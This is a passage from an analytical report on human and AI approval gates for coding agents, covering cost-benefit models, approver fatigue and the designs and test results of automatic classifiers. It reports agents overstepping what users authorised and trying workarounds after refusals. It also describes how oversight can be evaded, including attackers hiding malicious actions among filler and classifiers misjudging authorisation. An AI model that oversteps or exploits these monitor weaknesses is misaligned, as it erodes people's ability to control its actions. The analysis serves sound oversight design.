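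Company-wide figures gave a misleading picture of recovery. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For changes that received written human comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because more changes skipped this kind of review. If a company reports delay without the share of changes reviewed, a gate can appear faster only because fewer changes go through it.

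Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but total pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. These results are evidence against a sudden, widespread drop in quality. They also suggest that the lost human reviews had not been stopping large numbers of changes that developers would quickly have had to undo.

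The revert figures don't show that the company could do without those reviews. The automated reviewers may have caught faults that human reviewers no longer caught. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and some faults take months to appear. Reverts also can't reveal an increase in rare disasters. If 1 change in 1,000 caused serious damage and lighter review doubled that rate, the revert share would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, even if developers reverted every damaging change.

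Evidence from public GitHub projects points partly the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Agent-written changes also merged several times faster. But for 40.1% of them, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agents' work gets independent review more or less often than human work depends on how the researchers classify that developer. The two studies cover very different settings, so the company's experience shows only what can happen to an overloaded gate.

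### How delay reduces coverage

The software company routed changes around its slow gate by policy, and individual users can do the same with a setting. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

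Many of these rules allow much more than they appear to. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs, so an agent with this permission can do nearly anything without asking. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent list a folder without a prompt, removes useless requests with almost no loss of protection.

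Trębacz and colleagues found the same behaviour inside OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of users allowed all commands beginning with the word "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off. Other users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and its approval requests.

In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 agent actions reached outside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of these would have had to wait for a person. At 30 seconds each, the delay would have totaled six hours. With an automatic reviewer instead, the agent ended up stopping to ask the user for only three of the 10,000 actions.

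These figures don't prove that delay makes people bypass the gate. Some users bypass prompts because they trust the agent, find clicking tedious, or run the agent on a disposable machine where it can do little harm. The figures also don't measure the coverage of any particular gate. Although 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed, the share of actions that bypass them could be much higher, since people are likely to choose that mode for long tasks. A team can measure its own coverage by comparing a log of all the agent's actions with the log of approvals and counting the actions that should have had an approval but didn't.

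If slow answers lead people to bypass a gate, a faster gate can stop more dangerous actions overall even if it catches a smaller share of those it reviews. Suppose a careful gate stops 80% of the dangerous requests it receives, but is so slow that people send only half of the relevant actions through it. It then stops 40% of all dangerous actions. A quicker gate that catches 60% and covers 95% of actions stops 57%. This assumes that dangerous actions are no more likely than safe ones to bypass the gate. The database team could test whether delay leads to bypassing by giving some randomly chosen agents a second approver to shorten the wait, then checking whether their users write fewer broad rules.

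### Does removing the delay increase output?

Anthropic says that, among business customers that have adopted Claude Code's auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Fewer stops plausibly lead to more finished work, but the 25% figure may not measure that effect.

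Users chose whether to turn the mode on, and those who did may already have been more productive. He et al. found that developers at their company who adopted AI tools early had been producing more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations, even before adopting the tools. Anthropic doesn't describe the comparison group or say whether it adjusted for earlier output. Even an accurate count of pull requests would not measure how useful they were, and each one still needs a review before it can be merged.

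A team can use its own delay log to estimate how much more output it could get from automatic approval. If waiting for approval were the only difference, a 25% increase in output would mean that agents had spent 20% of their time blocked (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). A team whose agents are blocked 5% of the time could gain only about 5%. It might gain more if people started running several agents at once or leaving them to work overnight, which they can't easily do while each agent keeps stopping for approval. To measure that extra gain, the team would have to assign automatic approval to some developers at random and compare their finished work with everyone else's over several months.

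## Deciding which actions are worth an approval

A team that has measured its gate's catch rate and delay still has to decide whether stopping dangerous actions is worth the time the gate takes. The team should decide this separately for each class of action, because approval may be worthwhile for deleting customer records but a waste of time for reading them.

### The break-even test

For one class of action, a gate pays when

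base rate × catch rate × average harm > cost of attention + cost of delay + cost of false blocks

with every cost counted per request. The left side is the harm the gate prevents on an average request. The base rate and the catch rate are those for this class alone. Average harm is what one dangerous action costs if it goes ahead, averaged over mild and severe cases. It counts only the damage that remains after the team has undone what it can.

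The cost of attention is the time an approver spends on a request and on getting back into other work, times the approver's hourly cost. The cost of delay is the time the agent waits, times what an hour's wait costs the company, which is usually much less than what an hour of someone's time costs. The cost of false blocks is the share of requests that are safe, times the false-block rate, times the cost of the rework after one mistaken refusal.

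Other fields use the same arithmetic. Mueller and Stewart, in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, judge a security measure by the consequences of an attack, its likelihood, how much the measure reduces the risk, and what the measure costs. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a simpler rule for checking answers. An answer is worth reviewing when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it would prevent. If a review costs $1.67 and a fault costs $5,000, the threshold is about 1 in 3,000.

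That rule assumes that a review always finds the fault. If an approver catches only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 1 in 400 requests has to be dangerous before the same review is worthwhile. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) counts the expected loss from errors that remain after review as part of the cost of review. If enough errors remain, review is never worthwhile, however doubtful the document.

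A gate that cannot change the outcome prevents no harm. Its catch rate is zero, so the left side of the test is also zero, however harmful the action. This happens when the approver allows everything, or when the agent responds to a refusal by reaching the same result another way.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that can ask the user a question. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its choice and weighs that against the burden on the user. An answer that would leave the choice unchanged has no value, even if the agent is very unsure. In tests on four kinds of tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

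Sending the riskiest items to people can waste their time if the errors can't be fixed. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI-written answers by the probability of an error, multiplied by how fixable it is and how much it matters, and divided by the cost of review. The ranking was tested on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone sent almost as many wrong answers to review as the fuller ranking did, but the available evidence could correct only about 43 of them, compared with about 102 under the fuller ranking. Fixed rules decided which errors counted as correctable, so the experiment doesn't show how many human reviewers would have corrected. An approver only has to refuse an action, which is easier than repairing an answer, but the chance that a refusal prevents the harm also varies between requests.

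### A worked example

This example ignores false blocks, and all its figures are invented except the 13.6% catch rate. A company's agents make 100,000 requests a year, of which 100 are dangerous. Each dangerous action that goes ahead costs $5,000. An approver's time costs $100 an hour, and an hour of waiting costs $10.

The company could gate every request, with approvers spending 30 seconds on each. Or it could gate only the 5,000 riskiest requests, which contain 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, and have approvers spend three minutes on each.

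| | Gate everything | Gate the riskiest 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests at the gate | 100 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 50% |
| Attention per request | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Delay per request | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost per request | $1.67 | $7.50 |
| Cost per year | $167,000 | $37,500 |
| Harm averted at $5,000 each | $68,000 | $200,000 |
| Gain or loss | −$99,000 | +$162,500 |
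| Harm averted at $50,000 each | $680,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$513,000 | +$1,962,500 |

If each dangerous action costs $5,000, gating everything loses money. The 100 dangerous actions would cost $500,000 and the gate costs a third of that, so it would have to catch 33% of them to break even. The selective gate would have to catch about 9%.

If each dangerous action costs $50,000, even the poor gate saves more than it costs. A company that compared this gate only with having no gate would keep it, but the selective gate stops nearly three times as many dangerous actions for less than a quarter of the cost.

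The selective gate does better because it selects riskier requests and because approvers read them more carefully. Better selection alone would turn a loss into a gain. If approvers gave the riskiest 5,000 requests the same 30-second look and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, each catch would avert $5,000 of harm, for a total of $54,400 at a cost of about $8,300.

The 50% catch rate is less certain. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues makes it plausible that fuller prompts and more time help, but half of its requests were unsafe, compared with 1.6% of the riskiest requests in the invented example. In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer prompts didn't block a larger share of the overreach. If the three-minute reviews still caught only 13.6%, the selective gate would gain just $17,000 at a cost of $5,000 per dangerous action. At $50,000 per action, it would do slightly worse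 than gating everything.

Leaving out false blocks makes gating everything look better than it is. If approvers wrongly refused 3% of safe requests and each refusal caused $20 of rework, gating everything would cost another $60,000 a year. The selective gate would add only about $14,000, even with a false-block rate of 14%.

The selective gate leaves 95,000 requests unchecked, and 20 of them are dangerous. Checking all 95,000 for 30 seconds each would cost $158,000 and avert $13,600 of harm. Even if each dangerous action caused $50,000 of harm, the checks would avert $136,000, which is still less than they cost. They would break even at about $58,000 per dangerous action, but only if the extra work didn't make approvers read the riskiest requests less carefully.

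That condition is doubtful. The quick look would add 380 requests per working day and stop about three additional dangerous actions a year. If the added load lowered the catch rate on the riskiest 5,000 by more than 3.4 percentage points, the company would stop fewer dangerous actions overall than before.

### When more review lets more danger through

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026 by the independent researcher Emre Turan, simulates an approver whose attention wears out in this way. Turan wrote out 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated approver, and the rest went ahead.

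The approver's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, follows the formula

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests the approver has already received and C is the approver's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the approver stops every dangerous action at first. After 25 requests, each further one lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% after 65 requests and stays there.

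| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for approval let more danger through than sending 64% to 72% of them. At lower shares, the results got worse again because too many dangerous actions scored below the threshold and went ahead without approval.

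Sending an extra request for approval prevents harm only if the request is dangerous and the approver notices. It also makes the approver slightly less reliable on the requests that follow. Suppose the extra request has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the approver catches 60% of dangerous requests. Sending it adds 0.06 expected catches. If the approver is then 2 percentage points less likely to catch each dangerous request that follows while reliability is still falling, three such requests cancel the gain, and more than three make the extra review harmful overall.

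The best policy in this simulation depends heavily on whether the approver gets tired. Turan also calculated the policy with the lowest total penalty for an approver who never tires, with a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for asking the approver unnecessarily. That policy sent almost everything to the approver.

The results for a tiring approver depend on a curve that Turan assumed and nobody has observed in people, and he presents them as a reason to run a human study. The simulation also leaves out the mistakes that real approvers make from the beginning and the recovery that rest may bring them.

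The best share of actions to send for approval depends on how steeply reviewers' reliability falls and whether it recovers. If reviewers started out less reliable but their reliability fell in the same proportion, the best share wouldn't change, because the number of problems caught would shrink by the same proportion at every share. The catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell steeply enough to make the simulated pattern plausible, but two figures from different people aren't enough to establish a curve.

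Another simulation, in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), instead assumes that a person's performance rises as they warm up and then declines. Such an approver would also do badly with too few requests. A team can replace both assumptions with its own data by comparing approvers' results on planted tests from early and late in a session.

An attacker could exploit an approver's fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker hiding one malicious action among harmless filler. When the approver had a capacity of 25 and the policy sent 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 filler actions were enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. When the policy sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until there were about 100 filler actions, and it succeeded 80% of the time with about 250. Sending fewer routine actions for approval helps only if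 the malicious action scores high enough to reach the approver.

Partial review can also be the cheapest choice when approvers never tire. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a model in which one unreviewed error makes later ones worse:

cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Here a is the share of actions that go unreviewed, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when it is less. If h is 30% of c and β is 1.5, the lowest-cost policy is to review about 22% of actions. The book presents this as a conceptual model, without data, and treats all actions as equally risky. A company that can tell risky actions from safe ones should do better than one that reviews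 a random 22%.

### Sorting actions by what the team can undo

The break-even test needs a base rate and an average harm for every class, and a company setting up its first gate has neither. Reversibility and stakes are easier to judge, and together they suggest when a person should decide. For the customer database, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Suitable when | Example |
|---|---|---|
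| Allow within a sandbox | The action can't reach anything outside a closed environment | Testing a merge on a copy with invented customers |
| Allow with undo | The team can restore the earlier state quickly and completely | Reformatting phone numbers, with the old values saved |
| Review later | Harm is limited and the team can still undo it when the review takes place | Merging duplicate records, with backups kept for 30 days |
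| Ask a person | The action is hard to reverse, reaches outsiders or could do serious damage | Deleting live records or emailing every customer |

A sandbox can remove most approval requests. In the OpenAI snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the automatic reviewer refused only seven of the other 720. OpenAI advises users who see too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

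Irreversible actions may be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls through its developer interface, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call from its context, which often didn't show whether the call was part of a test. The figure also doesn't measure how much harm an action could do, even if it can be reversed. Restoring a live database from a backup may recover every record but still leave the company without sales for an afternoon.

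A good way to undo actions can make approval unnecessary. If it recovered 90% of the damage in the invented example, average harm would fall from $5,000 to $500. The selective gate would then prevent only $20,000 of harm a year while costing $37,500.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five levels of reversibility, each with a default policy. If an action changes nothing, the agent may take it freely. If the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, it may act and then notify someone. If a further step at a known cost would leave things acceptable, it should ask for approval or draw on a budget approved beforehand. If recovery needs another person or unlimited effort, it should ask every time. It should never take an irreversible action on its own initiative.

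An action qualifies for the second level, exact restoration, only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo command alone isn't enough. For example, an agent may be able to delete a public post, but people may already have read it.

Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file and then simulated a colleague's later change to another paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's change in all four variants they tried. Comparing and merging the versions removed only the program's edit, but when the program and the colleague had changed the same line, a person had to decide what to keep. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since. The database then looked exactly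 as it had before the agent acted, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery.

The third choice in the table, review later, therefore needs a deadline. If backups last 30 days and the review happens after 40, the team can find the mistake but not repair it. Changes by colleagues may prevent a clean undo much sooner.

Sorting also has to keep the dangerous actions in the group that people review. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs by an older Claude model and counted how many approval prompts different rules would have produced. Requiring approval for anything beyond reading would have produced 1,895 prompts in 1,209 harmless runs and paused 18 of 29 actions linked to successful attacks. Requiring it only for high-severity actions would have cut the prompts by 43%, to 1,087, but paused only 9 of the 29 actions.

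Their own rule paused all 29 with only nine more prompts than the read-or-write rule. It caught the 11 extra actions because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read any data. The replay shows when each rule would have triggered a prompt, but not how a person would have answered. The 29 actions were also a selection from a single model, so they don't establish how well the rule would work elsewhere.

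The invented example assumes that the riskiest 5% of requests contain 80% of the dangerous ones, and a company would have to check that assumption. The selective gate stops more dangerous requests than the gate on everything only if at least 28 of the 100 dangerous requests fall in the group it covers. The database owner can estimate the real number by reviewing a random sample of the actions that go ahead without approval.

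Judgments about which actions are risky often differ. When Turan had a language model judge his 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, it considered 45 safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Tool makers can also label their tools as read-only or destructive, but for 118 of 481 tools, these labels implied a different level from the one in Waghmare and Sufi's draft list. For 61 tools, the difference determined whether the gate would require approval. The draft list can't be assumed correct either, since one of the researchers, working with AI suggestions, later agreed with it on only 75 of 148 tools.

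AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval. Its guidance lets agents read freely, has one person approve low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If a language model sorted the actions instead, and read the same web pages and files as the agent, it could follow an attacker's instruction to call a dangerous request low-risk. Microsoft wants people to see only higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Anthropic recommends its automatic check except for high-stakes changes to live systems, which it advises users to review themselves.

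Fixed rules can't anticipate everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that people also review novel actions. When there are more requests than people can handle, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

The team should convert any percentage into a workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a percentage doesn't define a policy unless it comes with the expected number of cases people will have to handle. In the invented example, gating 5% of actions means 20 requests and an hour of reading per working day, while gating everything means 400 requests and more than three hours.

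### Plans compared with prompts

A company can also reduce the number of decisions by having people approve a plan before the agent begins. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is likely, since people approving by reflex would hardly reject so many. But closer scrutiny doesn't necessarily mean that they catch more dangerous actions.

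People reject plans for many reasons that have nothing to do with safety. A plan may solve the wrong problem, use a library the user dislikes or omit a feature. Similarly, in Anthropic's analysis of why users interrupt Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and preventing a dangerous action wasn't among the five common reasons listed. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. Some users may treat rejection as a normal part of drafting and reject two versions before accepting a third.

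Suppose five plans in 100 contain a dangerous step. An approver who rejects 39 plans at random will stop about two of the dangerous ones. An approver who rejects only the five dangerous plans stops them all, with a rejection rate of just 5%. To tell them apart, a company needs to plant dangerous steps in otherwise sensible plans, check how many are caught, and count the safe plans that are rejected.

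The two rejection rates also use different units, because a task has one plan but may have many prompts. If users rejected each prompt with an independent probability of 3%, they would reject at least one prompt in 39% of 16-prompt tasks, which is about as often as they reject a plan. Real rejections probably cluster in certain tasks and users, which would lower the 39%. A fair comparison would measure how many dangerous actions people stop per task and how much time they spend on approvals.

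In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, explanations from the planner helped people judge its plans more accurately. Letting the planner refine a plan seemed to increase people's trust but not their accuracy. A user who rejects a plan and receives a polished revision may therefore feel safer without being any better at finding its flaws.

Plans let people correct the approach before the agent has changed anything. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit each step of an AI assistant's plan before the assistant carried it out. With permission prompts, people can only approve or refuse the next command, and a refusal may not tell the agent what they object to. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out an entire approach.

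A plan can't reveal a danger that appears only while the agent is working, such as a malicious instruction in a file it hasn't opened yet. So a team could have the database's owner approve the plan for a clean-up, let the agent carry out the reversible steps, and require her approval again before any permanent deletion or any step outside the plan. She would make a few decisions instead of the dozens that approving every command might require.

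### When nobody can estimate the harm

The most serious objection to the break-even test is that average harm may depend on a disaster that has never happened. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 dangerous actions cost $5,000 each and the other costs $20 million, for an average of about $25,000. In the invented example, gating everything pays once average harm exceeds about $12,300, so including the disaster reverses the result. Yet with 100 dangerous actions a year and no gate, the company would have a 61% chance of going five years without the disaster.

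A company can calculate the smallest average harm per dangerous action that would justify a gate, without estimating the actual harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this threshold or break-even analysis. For the selective gate, the threshold is about $940. A company that is sure its average harm is higher doesn't need a precise figure.

Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that this solves the problem, because officials who can't estimate a risk may not be able to set reliable limits on it either. Groups dismiss dissenting views, and years of approving similar projects without an accident make people treat a small risk as zero. He cites oil-rig blowouts and the nuclear meltdown after a tsunami as disasters that officials failed to anticipate. He also warns against basing decisions on whether the harm will probably exceed the threshold, because a small chance of a much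 larger loss can matter more.

His criticism applies to any company whose agent has worked for a year without an accident. Such a company should use the average harm, including the worst cases it can imagine, and ask people outside the team to look for cases it has missed. It should also put potentially disastrous actions in a separate category, because averaging them with routine mistakes hides where the risk is. The selective gate should rank requests by expected harm, so that a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the whole database comes before a 1-in-100 chance of spoiling a draft.

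However, the possibility of a disaster doesn't justify a weak gate. If approvers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions and disasters are no easier to recognise, 86.4% of disasters still get through. As the stakes rise, the time spent on review matters less and the share of dangerous actions the gate stops matters more. In the example, the selective gate stops 40% of all dangerous actions, while the gate on every action stops 13.6%. Even 40% is far too low for an action that could ruin the company, so the company should remove the agent's ability to perform it.

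### What a gate may do besides stopping actions

An approval can also make someone accountable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording each approval against a named person, so that an investigator could trace an unthinking approval to the person who gave it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that when nobody can name an owner, escalating a decision can't produce a verdict that someone is accountable for. These are good reasons to name an owner for every agent and every class of action, but they don't require the owner to approve each request.

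Logging an approver's name doesn't ensure a careful decision, and the design in *Law at the Speed of AI* doesn't address the quality of the approver's judgment. If approvers face 400 requests a day and have 30 seconds for each, the log identifies whom to blame but doesn't show that anyone could have done the job properly. A company that requires approval for every action for the sake of accountability should at least know that, at $5,000 per dangerous action, the record would have to be worth $99,000 a year to justify the cost.

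Deterrence could also justify a gate with few refusals. An employee who knows that a colleague will see each deletion may give the agent more careful instructions, which would lower the base rate of dangerous requests. To break even through deterrence, the gate on everything would have to prevent about 23 of the 100 dangerous requests, at $5,000 each. To measure the effect, the company would have to assign gates at random to whole teams, because if it removed the gate from random requests, users would be equally careful with all of them. Deterrence would probably fade once users noticed that the approver allows everything.

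Early in a deployment, a company can learn how its agent behaves by reviewing more actions than the test justifies. It needs a base rate for each class of action before it can sort them, and it starts with no records. Experienced Claude Code users skip approval more often but also interrupt the agent more, and they seem to have changed how they supervise as they learned. Anthropic therefore advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action.

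The company learns only from requests that someone reads properly. In the invented example, gating everything for a month costs about $14,000, and the approvers see about eight dangerous requests, of which they would recognise about one at a catch rate of 13.6%. The same money would pay the database's owner for 140 hours of careful reading, enough to spend three minutes on each of 2,800 past actions, chosen mainly from the classes she knows least about. Her reading would not delay the agent, but she could only discover harm after it had happened.

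People should keep reviewing some actions regularly after this period. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a share of decisions for people, to keep up their skills and to supply examples for training AI systems. A team could choose these requests at random from classes that normally go ahead without approval. The harm these reviews prevent would not justify the time they take, so the team should set aside time for them as training and keep them few enough that approvers still read the dangerous requests with care.

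## Using a second AI model as the approver

A model can check requests that aren't worth a person's time. In the invented example, the selective gate left 95,000 requests a year unchecked, 20 of them dangerous, and having people glance at all of them cost far more than it saved. In March 2026, Anthropic's automatic approver caught 83% of dangerous actions in one test and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones in another. At those rates, a model would prevent $83,000 of harm a year and cause about $7,600 of rework, so it would save money at any price below about 79 cents per request.

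Many programmers now have such an approver without having chosen one. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood on 2 December 2026, interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283. Earlier versions did so only on some plans.

### One request through auto mode

In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, replaces most permission prompts. Suppose the programmer from the first example again asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The program around the agent first applies the user's own rules, except any broad enough to allow arbitrary programs, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

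Next, the program lets read-only actions through, so the agent can list the branches immediately. It also lets the agent edit most files in the project folder, since the programmer can inspect those edits through version control. A few sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.

The command to delete the branches belongs to neither group, so it goes to the classifier. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass at this stage, so the check usually takes little time and compute. If the first answer is to block, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons step by step before making a final decision. Anthropic says the classifier would block this deletion because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.

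A separate filter scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If they seem to contain planted instructions, it adds a warning.

### What the approver reads

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It removes all of the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent might write that the old branches clearly belong to the programmer, and the classifier might believe it. Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

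Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the real cases of overstepping, perhaps because a longer transcript gave the agent's framing more influence. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Under this design, the classifier can't check facts that the agent has looked up. If the agent finds a job's number in a list and cancels that job, the classifier receives the number but can't determine whose job it is. Anthropic has since found a safer way to give the classifier a few of these facts. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work in a repository, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

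Delegation causes a similar problem. When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the second one receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the first agent hands them over, when it can still compare them with what the user asked for.

In Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent feature for Codex, the reviewer instead reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. OpenAI says the reviewer can also look things up itself, but rarely does.

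### After a refusal

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent keeps working and looks for a safer way to reach the goal. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the programmer which ones to remove. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

In March, a session with no user present ended at that point. Anthropic now lets such sessions continue, although the refused action still doesn't run. That suits overnight work but removes a limit on how often a persistent agent can try.

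In most sessions, the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" as the reason for a refusal. Brandwine's experience at Amazon suggests this is a weakness, since he found that agents responded much better when they learned why an action was prohibited. Codex does return the reviewer's reasons, with an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

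### The March 2026 results

Anthropic published its first test results for auto mode on 25 March 2026. The tests used 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the 52 real cases of overstepping, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
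| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can release actions but can't block additional ones. Of the 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage flagged about 850, and the second released about 810 of those. It also released some of the dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The second stage lets through about one more of these, but it also prevents about 810 false blocks, which saves about $16,200 if each false block costs $20. It is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous action costs less than about $16,000. For actions that would cost more, a team can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask a person even in auto mode.

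The 17% is very uncertain because it comes from only nine misses. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, which for a miss rate p measured on n cases is

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives the range of about 9% to 30% mentioned earlier. At the upper end, the classifier would let through more than three times as many dangerous actions as at the lower end.

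The interval is also reliable only if the 52 cases are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed, which may also be the kind a model is most likely to miss.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These results are for a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so current rates may differ.

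### OpenAI's Auto-review and its 99% approval rate

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. In the snapshot of internal use described earlier, it reviewed 720 of 10,000 actions and refused seven. The agent then found another way four times and stopped for the user three times.

A 99% approval rate is as uninformative for a model as it is for a person, and the seven refusals could all have been mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it allowed 99.1% of them. If all those requests were safe, the reviewer wrongly refuses about 0.9% of safe requests, or six or seven in every 720.

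About 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto included a refusal, a rate that false blocks alone could produce. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal even if every action is safe.

A company can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests more easily than it can for a person. A team can run a model on thousands of dangerous examples in an afternoon, and the model won't get tired or become more alert because of the test. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overstepping. Combined with the 99.1%, this means an approval multiplies the odds that a request is safe by about 10.

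Auto-review refused 99.3% of artificial cases in which planted instructions had misled the agent, but that figure covers only three kinds of attack. The rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses were not serious and that its researchers often agreed with Auto-review. The lower figure is still the better starting point for a team that runs a customer database, because deletion and tampering are its main worries.

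In a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of harmful runs. A run counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than refusing the action that does the damage.

These rates are higher than Anthropic's 83%, but OpenAI measured them on artificial cases, and they could be lower on real ones. Anthropic's classifier caught 94% of artificial data leaks and 83% of real overstepping, though part of that gap may be due to the different kinds of danger.

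### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's production comparison, described earlier, uses real sessions rather than artificial cases. For each session that the company's safety systems had flagged, a model scored the harm from 0 to 10 and graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for harm, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10.

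Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

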